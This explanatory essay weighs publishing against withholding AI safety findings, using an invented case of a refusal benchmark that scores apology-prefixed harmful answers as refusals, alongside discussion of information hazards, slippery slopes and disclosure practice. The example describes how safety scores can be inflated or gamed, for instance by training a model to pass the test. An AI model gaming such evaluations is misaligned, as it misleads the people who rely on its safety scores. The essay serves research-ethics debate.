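# Publishing or withholding AI safety findings, and the argument that any knowledge could reach bad actors

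## The objection and what it is about

AI safety researchers have to decide how much of what they learn to make public. The term "safety finding" covers their test scores, descriptions of weaknesses, designs for safeguards and reports of things going wrong. AI researchers usually publish their results. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes the field's backlash against a closed-access journal and the growing number of top conferences that demanded code and data along with a paper. It also describes a growing worry about misuse. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, includes both attitudes. One of its principles is that AI research should remain open to everyone, and another is that it is prudent to restrict publication where misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health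 or safety.

In one example, a researcher is checking a safety test that many companies run on their models before release. The test program sends a model several hundred harmful requests and counts the refusals. She notices that the program counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, even if the model then supplies what was requested. The scores are therefore too high, and for a few models much too high. When she drafts a paper about this, a colleague tells her not to publish it because it would help bad actors. They would learn which models are easier to misuse than the scores suggest, and a careless developer would learn how to get a good score with little effort.

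Both of these things could happen. It is less clear what the researcher should conclude from that.

### The possibility form and the slope form

The colleague is using an argument that turns up wherever people discuss dangerous knowledge: nobody should share a piece of knowledge that could fall to someone who would misuse it. Call this the objection. People who use it rarely state all of it. With the unspoken premise put back in, it runs:

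1. If the researcher publishes the finding, anyone can read it.
2. Some of the people who could read it want to cause harm.
3. The finding could help one of them to do so.
4. Nobody should do anything that could help someone else to cause harm.
5. Therefore the researcher should not publish the finding.

This is the possibility form of the objection. Premises 1 and 2 hold for almost anything on the open internet, and premise 3 requires only an imaginable case in which an attacker (anyone who would use the finding to cause harm) gets some use out of the paper. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 4. The premises leave out how likely the harm is, how large it would be, what attackers already know, and what the paper would do for defenders (the people trying to prevent harm). Critics of the objection start from these omissions.

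The argument resembles what Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, calls argument from negative consequences, which holds that if A comes about, bad consequences will plausibly follow, so A should not come about. People reason this way when they read the side effects on a medicine bottle. Walton regards it as legitimate in many instances, though it supports only a tentative conclusion, which exceptions and critical questions can overturn. The possibility form differs from his scheme mainly in using "could" instead of "plausibly".

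The colleague might mean something else, though. Perhaps the paper is harmless in itself and the fear is about what comes after it. Walton reproduces a scheme for arguments of that sort by the philosopher Nils Holtug, and it fits the case with little change:

1. The researcher is considering whether to publish the flaw in the test.
2. If she does, other people will probably follow with more usable material: a ranking of the models with the most inflated scores, then the requests that those models answer, then a collection of the answers.
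3. The collection of answers would help attackers, and nobody should publish it.
4. Therefore the researcher should not publish the flaw.

This is the slope form. People often compress it into one step ("publish this and next they'll be publishing recipes"), which hides how much the argument depends on premise 2. On Walton's account, a slope is slippery when it has a grey area where nobody can say exactly at what point the acceptable ends, and whoever enters that area loses the power to stop. Publication seems to meet both conditions. No one can point to the sentence at which a description of a flaw becomes a set of instructions, and the researcher cannot control what other people write once her paper is out.

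Walton traces the argument to a 1910 book by Alfred Sidgwick, who described a worry about consistency, that doing the first thing would logically bind us to do something plainly wrong. The researcher can answer this version by drawing a line, for instance by publishing scores but never collected answers. However, a line may not be enough. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. On this definition, whether those others are likely to distinguish A from B matters much more than whether one can draw a principled distinction.

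Volokh was writing about laws and court decisions, but several of his mechanisms also apply to papers. A first step can make the next one easier, as when later authors start from a flaw that someone else has already located. It can also lead readers to regard printing certain kinds of detail as normal. Or each step may be too small for anyone to bother contesting. Volokh adds that a first step can also make the feared outcome less likely. If the paper leads the maintainers to repair the test, there may be no reason to produce a ranking of inflated scores. He also warns that slope reasoning can itself do harm, through what he calls the slippery slope inefficiency, in which a measure that many people agree is beneficial fails because some of them fear what would follow it. In this case, the researcher would withhold the corrected scores because she feared a document that nobody has written.

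LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, objects that Volokh's definition is too wide because it includes every argument from bad consequences, when only some of them are slippery slopes. The distinction matters here because the possibility form and the slope form need different evidence. The possibility form depends on what an attacker could do with this paper. The slope form depends on how other researchers will behave after reading it, which people can partly judge from what a field published after earlier papers of the same type. Walton also warns that students who have just learned about slippery slopes tend to apply the label to any argument from negative consequences, which makes the other side look as if it had committed a fallacy. If a colleague is worried about what this paper could do today, calling that worry a slippery slope doesn't address it.

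### What a safety finding can consist of

The researcher has several kinds of finding from the flawed test, and she could publish some without the others. The table lists the kinds of safety finding, with an example of each from that test.

| Kind of finding | Example | What an attacker would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Tests that count refusals can make a model look safer than it is | Nearly everything, starting with finding out which tests and which models |
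| Test result | A list of twenty models with the old score and the corrected score of each | Choose a weak model and work out how to misuse it |
| Described flaw | The program counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal | Get hold of a model and train it to exploit the scoring |
| Design of a defence | A second program that reads whole answers, with an account of how it judges them | Search for answers that the new program also misjudges |
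| Incident report | A company trusted the score, released a model, and later found customers writing fraudulent letters with it | Find a model that still has the weakness and repeat the misuse |
| Code, data or model weights | The test program, the requests, the models' full answers, and a model trained to show the problem | Often little: run the program or read the file |

Model weights are the numerical parameters a model acquires in training. When a developer publishes them ("open weights"), anyone can download and run the model.

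Kinds of findings differ mainly in how much work a reader must do to cause harm with them. Whittlestone and Ovadya list some things that affect whether a capability will do significant damage: whether malicious people are aware of it and paying attention, what skills and resources they need to use it, and whether the return is high enough for them to keep using it. A general warning mostly affects awareness. Code can remove much of the need for skill, and the weights of a trained model spare the user the cost of training one. An incident report can provide information about the return because it contains evidence that a certain misuse worked.

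Even within the last row, the risks differ greatly. The program that counts refusals is of little use to a criminal. The file of full answers may contain the harmful material that the requests asked for, which would make it the most dangerous thing in the folder. But the researcher's claim is about the scoring, and most readers could understand it without seeing the answers.

### Information hazards

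The colleague may well say that the paper is an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His catalogue of these hazards covers much more than misuse, including spoiled plots, embarrassment and unwelcome knowledge of one's own prospects, and fewer of its entries concern attackers.

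He distinguishes a data hazard, where specific details create the risk (his examples include a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon), from an idea hazard, where a general idea is enough without details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb could be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes just showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed. The rows in the table therefore can't be ranked simply, because an expert attacker may get most of what they need from a general warning, while an unskilled one may be unable to use the code.

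An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to an especially potent idea, even one already in print. Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search through an enormous number of possible ways to do harm, and that discussing where we are weakest shortens the search. On his account, the worry therefore remains even when the information is already public. Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example of a book that gained readers from a ban is *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after the Thatcher government tried to stop it.

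Two further entries, enemy hazards and development hazards, concern what happens once the information has spread. An enemy hazard arises when an enemy or potential enemy becomes stronger by learning something. Bostrom's example is military research, where a country's inventions may be used against it after spies or leaks carry them abroad. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people in general new capabilities and some of the consequences are bad, and it does not depend on an existing rivalry. A study of why models fail a safety test might pose both hazards if fraudsters could use it now and developers could also learn from it how to build more capable systems.

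The everyday use of "infohazard" has drifted. In *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, Yudkowsky distinguishes information that hurts the person who hears it, like the ending of a novel, from information that helps the average hearer but does damage when many people have it. The objection is about the second kind. He worries that using the same word for both gives the second kind the strange and mystical connotations of the first.

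The label is also weaker than it sounds. *What are information hazards?*, an explainer from Convergence Analysis, a group concerned with existential risk, stresses that the definition is about risks, so writing about a technology that might well be dangerous can create an information hazard even if later work shows the technology to be harmless. The explainer suggests "potential information hazard" when people think there might be some harm but have no specific reason to expect it, and it advises against applying the unqualified term to all biological research. One reader commented that if all basic research counted, the concept would become "rather vacuous". By this usage, the colleague can call the paper an information hazard because he has named two ways it might help someone, but he has shown only that there is a risk.

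Bostrom did not think that identifying a hazard settles what to do about it. He wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response", meaning that people should carry on as though the hazard did not exist. Even after counting the hazards, the benefits of information may be so large that society invests too little in gathering and spreading it, and ignorance has its own dangers. The end of his paper does not choose between two attitudes. One is to ask, with outsiders taking part, which areas of knowledge we should promote and which we should leave alone or even impede. The other is to stay loyal to open inquiry and accept the resulting harm. He suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for the second attitude is itself an information hazard, which he calls a norm hazard. This is also a slippery-slope argument, but in favour of publication: norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and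 convenient exceptions could wear them away.

### Between full publication and silence

The objection concludes that researchers "should not publish", which leaves out the options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the decision into what to release (content), when (timing) and to whom (distribution). They note that AI researchers already make such choices, often for practical and commercial reasons. Few groups always publish systems that others can run, many papers lack the data and code needed for easy replication, and authors run media campaigns for only some results. They add that these practices do not justify further restriction.

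For the researcher with the flawed test, the options include these:

- Delay. She finishes the paper and holds it until the maintainers have corrected the scoring program.
- Partial publication. She reports the flaw and the corrected scores and leaves out the models' answers. If the answers are already in the draft, she removes them, which is redaction.
- Managed access. She gives the full answers only to people she has vetted, who agree to conditions such as not passing them on.
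- Private warning. She tells the maintainers, and perhaps the companies that rely on the test, before anyone else. If she then informs the public after a set time, or once a fix exists, the procedure is coordinated disclosure.

Researchers can combine publishing and withholding through a staged release, in which they put out a model or a result in steps and watch for misuse between steps. One example is Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to generate fake news so that others could study the threat. According to *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, the team published its research, the dataset and the code for building the model. For some months, researchers had to email the team for the larger model's weights, which it then released openly.

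Private warning comes from computer security. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) reports that people who find a critical software vulnerability generally notify the developers before announcing it, so that engineers have time to write a patch. Several experts suggested to Axios that researchers in other areas of computer science could similarly hold back a potentially harmful result until they could publish a countermeasure with it. A middle course would be to publish the result but withhold some details. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, said that selective openness would definitely set research back but that this was worth it.

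How well the disclosure model transfers depends on whether someone who can fix the fault can be warned. The flawed test has maintainers, who might correct a scoring rule in an afternoon. But a general tendency of AI models to behave well under observation has no maintainer, and a private warning about it would reach a few companies while everyone else kept trusting the results. Even for the test, delay leaves some people worse off, because a hospital choosing a model this month would still rely on the inflated scores.

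Other options come before publication. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risks when a project begins, as biomedical researchers do when they submit proposals to a review board, and Bostrom mentions investing less in certain kinds of discovery. He also notes that when partial information is dangerous, the remedy may be to provide more. The researcher's list of corrected scores might be a case of this. On its own, it shows an attacker which models are weak. Published with an account of the flaw and a working replacement for the scoring program, it also lets the models' developers measure whether they have fixed the weaknesses.

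Each of these measures changes one of the facts in the colleague's argument. Managed access reduces the number of people who can read the finding, and leaving out the answers reduces what an attacker could do with it. Misuse remains possible, since a vetted reader can leak a file and an engineer who receives a private warning can talk. If the colleague keeps premise 4 unchanged, he must also oppose the private warning.

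## Why possible misuse is not enough to justify withholding

The colleague would have to oppose many things besides the private warning. If nobody may do anything that could help someone else cause harm, most everyday AI safety work is off limits, including some that he presumably approves of and does himself. Philosophers say an argument like this proves too much.

### The proves-too-much test

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning also leads to conclusions that the person making it would reject. Suppose a man says that shops should stop selling a particular kitchen knife because a buyer could stab someone with it. A buyer could also hurt someone with any other kitchen knife, a hammer or a car. He can either accept that shops should stop selling those too or name something that sets this knife apart. If he names something, his case rests on that feature and not on the mere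 fact that a buyer could stab someone.

The test shows that some premise is false or too broad, but not which one. It also doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong in this case, since there might be a good reason to stop selling that knife.

The objection that a safety finding could be misused also applies to many other publications. A careless developer could train a model to pass a published safety test, and anyone who reads how a filter works could look for the requests it misses. A chemistry textbook could help a poisoner, and a statistics textbook could help someone fake a clinical trial. Burglars could use a recall notice for a faulty lock to decide which doors to try. Since all of these could be misused, the mere possibility of misuse can't help anyone decide which to publish and which to withhold.

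The colleague's own advice also fails the test. By saying that the paper would help bad actors, he has told anyone who heard him that it contains something bad actors would want, which is the kind of signal Bostrom discusses under attention hazards.

Keeping the paper off the internet would not be enough either. If the researcher shows it to three people in her group, one of them could lose a laptop, and even if she shows it to nobody, someone could break into her computer. She can be sure that no attacker will get the finding from her only if she never looks for it, so premise 4 forbids checking the safety test in the first place. Doing nothing could also help an attacker who has already noticed that the program counts apologies as refusals. If staying silent counts as doing something, premise 4 forbids both publishing and not publishing. A defender of the premise can reply that omissions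 don't count, but he should then explain why to the people who rely on the inflated scores.

Hardly anyone who raises the objection means it this literally. The colleague would probably say that he meant a serious chance of serious harm. That premise is reasonable, and it no longer justifies withholding every finding. But he now has to estimate the harm and benefit of publishing, which his original argument didn't do.

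### Two findings with the same chance of misuse

The argument that any knowledge could reach bad actors leaves out how likely and how large the benefits and harms are, and these can differ greatly between findings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Finding A is a flaw in a test's scoring program. Publishing it has a 50% chance of preventing 100 units of harm, because the maintainers may repair the test, and a 5% chance of causing 20 units. Finding B is a file of the models' full answers. Publishing it has a 5% chance of preventing 100 units, because someone might use it to build a better filter, and a 5% chance of causing 1,000.

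| | Finding A: the scoring flaw | Finding B: the file of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 50% × 100 = 50 | 5% × 100 = 5 |
| Expected harm caused | 5% × 20 = 1 | 5% × 1,000 = 50 |
| Net value of publishing | +49 | −45 |

Attackers could misuse either finding, and the chance that publication causes harm is the same for both, so someone who considered only whether misuse is possible, or even how likely it is, would treat them alike. But on these numbers, the researcher should publish the flaw and withhold the answers. She should publish the flaw even if misuse were certain, because the net value would still be 50 − 20 = +30.

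People who think that helping to cause harm is worse than failing to prevent it can count caused harm more heavily in the sum. With a weight of ten, the total for publishing the flaw is still 50 − 10 = +40. But if they give caused harm infinite weight, they are in effect accepting premise 4 again.

The result for the file of answers is less certain because it depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of causing 1,000 units of harm were 0.5% instead of 5%, publication would break even, and few people could say with confidence which figure is closer. The colleague might reply that people should assume the worst when the possible harm is enormous and the estimates are poor. Withholding a finding because of uncertainty is defensible for a few kinds of finding, but it still requires a specific reason to expect enormous harm, because one can imagine a route from almost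 any chemistry textbook to a catastrophe.

Nobody can do this calculation for every email. Michael Aird (2020), in *Information hazards: why you should care and what you can do*, argues that constant worry about such hazards would be "paralyzing and unnecessary" and proposes a quick screen. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, summarised the screen in a 2021 reading list. The first step is to judge the information's potency, meaning how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. Information with low potency can be shared. If potency is high, the second step is to judge counterfactual rarity, meaning how many other people already have the information or soon will. If many do or will, restricting it achieves little, and the effort should go into controlling how people use it, as when a government outlaws building a weapon whose design is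 widely known. Information that is both potent and rare needs careful thought before anyone shares it. The scoring flaw would probably pass at the first step, but the file of answers might not.

### When a slope is real

The slippery-slope version of the objection is harder to dismiss because it depends on a prediction that if the researcher publishes the flaw, other people will go on to publish something worse. That can be true of one finding and false of another, so this version doesn't necessarily justify withholding every finding. It would do so only if it were enough that something worse could follow, rather than that it probably would.

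Walton (1992) argued that a slope argument, used correctly, can reasonably shift the burden of proof in a discussion. If the colleague describes a likely sequence, the researcher owes him an answer, but the colleague hasn't yet won the argument. Walton sorted slope arguments by whether they rely on causes, precedents, vague concepts or a mixture of these. Volokh lists six possible routes down one disputed slope, from registering guns to confiscating them, including changed attitudes, political momentum and a shrinking number of gun owners. He finds only two fairly plausible: a register makes confiscation easier because the government knows which houses to search, and it may also supply the legal grounds for searching them. The colleague would likewise need to name a route and say why it is likely.

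One possible route is precedent. Volokh points out that a rule of equal treatment can lead people from a first decision to a second, because a court may hold that it is unfair to allow one and refuse the other. Something similar could happen at a journal, where an author whose dataset the editors refused can point to a similar one they printed last year. But this route looks weak for the flawed test, because editors can call last year's decision a mistake more easily than a court can, and corrected scores don't much resemble a collection of harmful answers.

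People can also become less resistant to a proposal without any formal precedent. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, an instalment of Volokh's article on his group blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how people infer from a rule's existence that its justification is probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same justification. Their inference depends on what they think the justification is, so the researcher has some influence over the lesson readers take from her paper. If she writes that she left out the answers because they would help attackers, readers see an example of withholding alongside one of publishing. They may conclude that she should have published the answers too if she writes only that science should be open.

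An assurance that one measure won't lead to a broader one is poor evidence that it won't. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* cites a local official in Princeton who said in 1993 that there was "no 'slippery slope'" towards a total ban on smoking in public places, and that her commission was mainly concerned with minors' access to cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants. Opinion about smoking might have shifted anyway, so the sequence doesn't show that the first measure led to the second, but it does show that the official's distinction between them didn't stop the commission from adopting both.

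The most worrying case for safety findings may be a set of pieces that are harmless alone and dangerous together. This is closest to Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism, where a first step leaves less work for whoever wants to take the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack requires four pieces of information. If the first is published and each of the other three has an independent 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all four become public is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If the other three are already public, publishing the fourth completes the set for certain. Yet publishing the fourth may seem the easiest to justify, because three quarters of the material is already out and the new part looks small.

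This can happen without anyone changing their attitude. Volokh thinks slippery slopes would be unlikely in an idealised world where voters were fully rational, had unlimited time, and ranked policies in a simple order from one extreme to the other, because a measure unpopular today would still be unpopular tomorrow. But publication involves no vote, so one author can supply the missing piece even if everyone else in the field disapproves. The sensible precaution is to ask what would still be missing after this paper, which requires some knowledge of what others have published or are about to publish.

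The lack of a sharp boundary between describing a flaw and giving instructions is a weaker reason for worry. Walton discusses an old puzzle about baldness, in which no single hair makes the difference between a bald man and one with a full head of hair. It is a fallacy to conclude that the two men don't differ, and some textbooks call it the argument of the beard. Similarly, a paper that describes a flaw can fall clearly short of instructions, even if nobody can say exactly where instructions begin.

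Philosophers still disagree about what counts as a slippery slope argument. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, objects that Walton's account doesn't distinguish these arguments from other arguments about consequences. *Living on a Slippery Slope* concedes that some are cogent but recommends avoiding them in moral and political debate, because people mainly use them to defend the status quo by making change frightening. For the researcher, the definition matters less than whether anyone is likely to take the next step toward misuse. None of this literature measures how often that happens after a safety paper is published.

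### The slope towards secrecy

Volokh also asks what to do when either choice seems to start a slippery slope. Suppose the researcher withholds the whole paper, and next year her group withholds a weaker result because it withheld this one. New members infer from the practice that such findings must be dangerous, and eventually nobody remembers that the first case was borderline.

The difficulty of judging cases one by one can add to the pressure. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, an intermediate position may be hard to maintain because somebody has to make and review decisions under a complicated rule, and they will make errors. Its example is the US Supreme Court, which came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed hard to apply. In that case the simpler rule was the more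 permissive one. A laboratory that gets tired of reviewing papers could likewise decide to publish everything, or to publish nothing without special permission.

Whether a finding is published or withheld probably depends on incentives, which conflict. Researchers get little credit for withholding a dangerous paper, which encourages them to publish. But their employers' lawyers are more likely to hear about a paper that caused trouble than about one that nobody wrote, so employers may prefer to withhold.

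According to one essay in Nonlinear's reading list, people may maintain secrecy "well past the time at which it begins to be a net impediment", because its gains are easy to see while its harms build up slowly. Corey Wood, who compiled the list, noted that the essay gives no examples and asked why private companies, which routinely keep product development secret, don't fail in the same way. Even if norms of secrecy have social harms, the evidence for a slippery slope towards secrecy is therefore about as thin as the evidence for a slippery slope towards publishing recipes, and anyone who relies on one of these arguments has to take the other seriously.

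Volokh suggests dealing with slippery slopes by setting firm limits, which he argues can make people more willing to accept a small step. If voters know that a constitutional right blocks a total ban, they can support a minor regulation with less fear of what comes next. Firm limits could help with both slopes here. If a research group adopted a rule that it never publishes collected answers, the colleague might accept the paper about the scoring flaw. If it also decided to publish anything it withholds after a year unless someone gives new reasons against it, people who fear creeping secrecy could accept the delay.

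### An exchange about catastrophic risks

In 2018 two people debated many of these points on the Effective Altruism Forum. On 23 June Alexey Turchin posted *Informational hazards and the cost-effectiveness of open discussion of catastrophic risks*, which dealt with threats to human survival and took many of its examples from biology. He called a blanket information-hazard objection "too general", because any significant new research on such threats changes what people know, and even good news about a method of prevention may help someone overcome it.

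Turchin proposed weighing each public statement instead:

V = ΔI − ΔI_H

V is the value of the statement, ΔI is the increase in the probability of survival from better preparation, and ΔI_H is the increase in the probability of catastrophe from bad actors learning of the idea. This is the sum from the table above, counting only human extinction as a harm.

Turchin gave no estimate of either quantity for any actual statement. He argued instead that people who want to prevent extinction need a full list of the risks, while an attacker needs the technical knowledge for just one of them and so gains little from a list. He concluded that strategic discussion should be open but should leave out dangerous technical details. He also thought that closed discussion distorts priorities, and that people overestimate the risk from asteroids and underestimate biological risks because they hear more about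 asteroids. He recommended that anyone with a possibly dangerous idea check whether it is already in print, ask a respected scientist in private, avoid sensational presentation, and describe ways to reduce the risk along with the risk itself.

Gregory Lewis, who worked on biological risks, wrote the longest reply. He agreed that almost anything could have some downside and that never discussing anything seemed a poor approach. He thought people should disclose hazardous information only when the benefits outweigh the harm, and in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. Neither he nor Turchin argued that possible misuse alone justifies withholding information. They disagreed about how the benefits and harms usually compare, and Lewis thought Turchin's precautions were generally too lax.

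He doubted that general ideas are safe to discuss while technical details are dangerous. The insight that something could be misused may account for most of the danger, as with Bostrom's idea hazards, because the details are easier to work out. Even pointing to a neglected area that might contain hazards could lead others to investigate it. Turchin's argument about lists is weaker if an attacker finds an item on the list that they had never considered.

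Lewis also rejected the assumption that attackers would rediscover most things. "Not all plausible bad actors are sophisticated", he wrote, and a typical criminal or terrorist could pick up an idea from someone else that he would not have had himself. Lewis therefore wanted to judge novelty by what a relatively uninformed attacker knows, even if the idea is already buried in the scientific literature. Nonlinear's list gives an example: tampering with painkiller capsules had long been feasible, but cases came all at once after one was publicized. Turchin had suggested that so much dangerous material was already public that making things worse would be difficult. Lewis emphatically disagreed and could not imagine being confident enough of that to base a strategy on it.

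His most practical point was that in biology, and he thought elsewhere too, the people who can reduce a given risk are usually few and known. Telling them privately keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the harm, so the right comparison is between publication and a targeted warning. Suppose a targeted warning keeps 80% of the benefit and cuts the chance of misuse from 5% to 0.2% (both figures are invented). For the file of answers, the net value rises from −45 to 4 − 2 = +2. For the scoring flaw, it falls from +49 to just under +40, because the lost benefit outweighs the avoided harm. A targeted warning is therefore better than publication for some findings and worse for others. It also requires knowing whom to tell, which is easier with a dangerous experiment than with a safety test whose scores people use in places the researcher has never heard of.

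Lewis added that a researcher can publish a secret finding later but can't make a published one secret again, and he took this irreversibility as a reason for more caution under uncertainty. How much more depends on whether she could learn anything by waiting. Suppose that in three months she will find out whether the chance of misuse is zero or 10%, with each equally likely. Publishing the file of answers would be worth +5 if the chance is zero and 5 − 100 = −95 if it is 10%, in which case she would withhold it. Waiting is therefore worth 2.5 on average, minus any loss from the delay, compared with −45 for publishing now and 0 for never publishing. She would publish the scoring flaw in either case, at +50 or +48, so waiting would gain her nothing and people would go on using the wrong scores for three months. Irreversibility by itself cannot be a reason to withhold, because every publication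 is irreversible.

Withholding a finding can also have irreversible effects. Another commenter imagined that someone had persuaded the designers of the programming language C to handle lists more securely, and everyone else to avoid insecure languages. Programmers today would then not be struggling with so much insecure C code and the habits that grew up around it. The commenter thought this applies mainly to threats that start small and become entrenched as a technology spreads. A flawed safety test could be such a threat, because correcting it may be much harder once companies and regulators have built their rules around its scores.

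Turchin wrote that biological risks could exterminate humanity before superintelligent AI arrives, but that proving it would require information that might itself be hazardous. In the comments, one reader asked how anyone could assess the credibility of such a statement, since people could use it as "a general purpose argument for almost everything". Turchin offered to send a draft. People outside the conversation had no way to check the claim, but it could still have been true, and a private reader with the right knowledge could have checked it.

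### "It will come out anyway"

The possibility that someone else will disclose an idea is likewise not enough to justify publishing it. Turchin suggested that people who care less about prevention will soon disclose some ideas anyway. Lewis replied that if one wouldn't want to disclose an idea, delaying its spread usually matters more than disclosing it first, unless one knows that disclosure is imminent, which is rare.

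In the invented example, publishing the file of answers causes 50 units of expected harm and prevents 5. If attackers would have obtained the file just as soon without her (call this counterfactual possession), the harm isn't her doing. A 50% chance of this reduces her share of the expected harm to 25, for a net value of −20. The chance has to reach 90% before publication breaks even, and that assumes defenders still get the full benefit. Knowing only that something "could come out anyway" is therefore no more useful for deciding whether to publish than knowing only that it "could be misused". Passwords could come out anyway, and so could tomorrow's exam paper, which the school has good reason to lock up in the morning even though it will be public by the afternoon.

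A more sweeping version of the argument holds that secrecy never works. *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a forum post, starts from the saying that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead. Its author infers that the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everyone, and adds that nothing can be all that dangerous once everybody knows how it works. The author concludes that partial secrecy is "basically just a power play" and that anyone who suspects that one other person knows a hazard has a duty to broadcast it.

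By that reasoning, a programmer who shares a newly found software flaw with one colleague must tell the whole world. The author doesn't quite accept this, because the duty applies only after "some sort of responsible disclosure process" with the local government. That process works only if several people can keep a secret for a while. The author also acknowledges that others may see a difference between a secret that is permanently stable and one that is stable for a long time. The case for coordinated disclosure rests mostly on that difference, because the secret has to last only until a fix exists. The second rule fails when knowing how an attack works doesn't give people a way to stop it. One commenter distinguished hazards that people can mitigate from those they can't, and thought responsible disclosure seemed the best strategy.

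People who think that secrets always leak may also be generalising from a biased sample. The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information spreads it. In its summary of work on the effect, Nonlinear points out that successful suppression goes unseen. Most coverage of the effect repeats about ten core examples, and nobody knows how many attempts at secrecy attracted no attention.

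A related argument, that attackers already know the weaknesses, is much older than computing. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), by A. C. Hobbs and George Dodd, appeared soon after Hobbs, an American locksmith, caused a public controversy by picking locks that the English considered secure. Many well-meaning people thought that discussing the weaknesses of locks would teach dishonesty. The treatise calls this a fallacy, because rogues "already know much more than we can teach them" and knew a good deal about picking locks long before locksmiths discussed it among themselves. Charles Tomlinson, who edited the book, had asked a professor at King's College, London, whether to explain the defects of English locks to the general reader. The professor was in favour because exposing the defects would spur inventors to fix them, a reason that would hold even if some burglars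 did learn something.

People still use the argument that attackers already know. In *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a December 2025 post listed on the EA Forum's *Information hazard* page, Kat Woods answers people who fear that openly discussing threats to cause mass suffering could give an artificial superintelligence (ASI) ideas. Her claim is about a mind that would know nearly everything, so it may well be easier to defend than the claim about burglars.

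The claim about burglars had critics at the time. Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* agrees that the method of picking these locks was already in print, in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, nearly twenty years earlier. But it says that, fortunately for the owners of safes, "very few people did know" until Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", provided that the lock-picker had the necessary tools and fingers. Both accounts could be partly right if skilled burglars already knew the method and ordinary thieves learned it from the publicity. Neither passage counts burglaries by this method before and after the controversy, which we would need to judge how much the publicity added.

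## Models of who gains from a disclosure

How much harm the publicity about locks did depends mostly on which burglars already knew the method. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe generalised the question in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which lists the factors that determine whether published research will help attackers or defenders more. Their framework has no equations or measurements. Other authors, before and since, have modelled parts of the question mathematically, which makes it easier to see how far the answer depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

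### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe begin their discussion of attackers with counterfactual possession, which means having the knowledge even without the disclosure. Attackers with the right skills and equipment can discover it independently, and they may share it with each other. Anyone who runs the flawed safety test and reads twenty of the answers will probably notice the apology rule. Attackers are much less likely to find a weakness that took a laboratory a year of computing to find. Like Lewis, Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging counterfactual possession by the most capable attacker, such as a state propaganda agency.

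The attacker must also find the publication, understand it and be able to apply it. It may contain everything the attacker needs, or it may be useless without a large investment in equipment and further knowledge. Attackers can also use knowledge meant for defence, for example by learning from a detector's design what to avoid. This matters more for safety findings than for most research, because so many of them describe defences.

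Together, these factors imply that attackers of middling skill gain most, because they can use the finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" and draw it as a curve. The table uses invented numbers to show how the curve arises. Its last column multiplies the chance that an attacker can use the finding by the chance that he would not have had it anyway.

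| Attacker | Can use the finding | Would have had it anyway | Gains from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Skilled | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Expert | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

The zone is wider for some findings. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even expert attackers gain a lot from reading about it. If the finding comes with code that anyone can run, novices gain too. One publication often contains several kinds of knowledge that help different people. The insight helps strong teams that had not quite reached it, while the code mostly helps weaker teams, because experts could write it themselves from the paper. Suppose the researcher attached a working program to her paper, and this raised the novices' chance of using the finding from 5% to 50%. Their gain would rise tenfold, while the experts' would hardly change. What she attaches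 could therefore matter more than whether she publishes the paper.

### What defenders gain

Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something useful from it that they would not otherwise have known. It might help them develop a solution, or it might only alert them to the problem. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about the one disclosed, but it adds little when a technology has one obvious misuse that everyone has already thought of.

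Knowing about a problem doesn't protect anyone until somebody solves it. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would work on a solution after the disclosure, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread. A small change may fix a superficial weakness, but a weakness built into the way a system works may have no effective fix. A website's owner can install a fix once for all its visitors, while a fix that requires millions of people to replace equipment or change their habits may never reach most of them.

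There is a reasonable case for publishing a software flaw once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw even if no one publishes it, because finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

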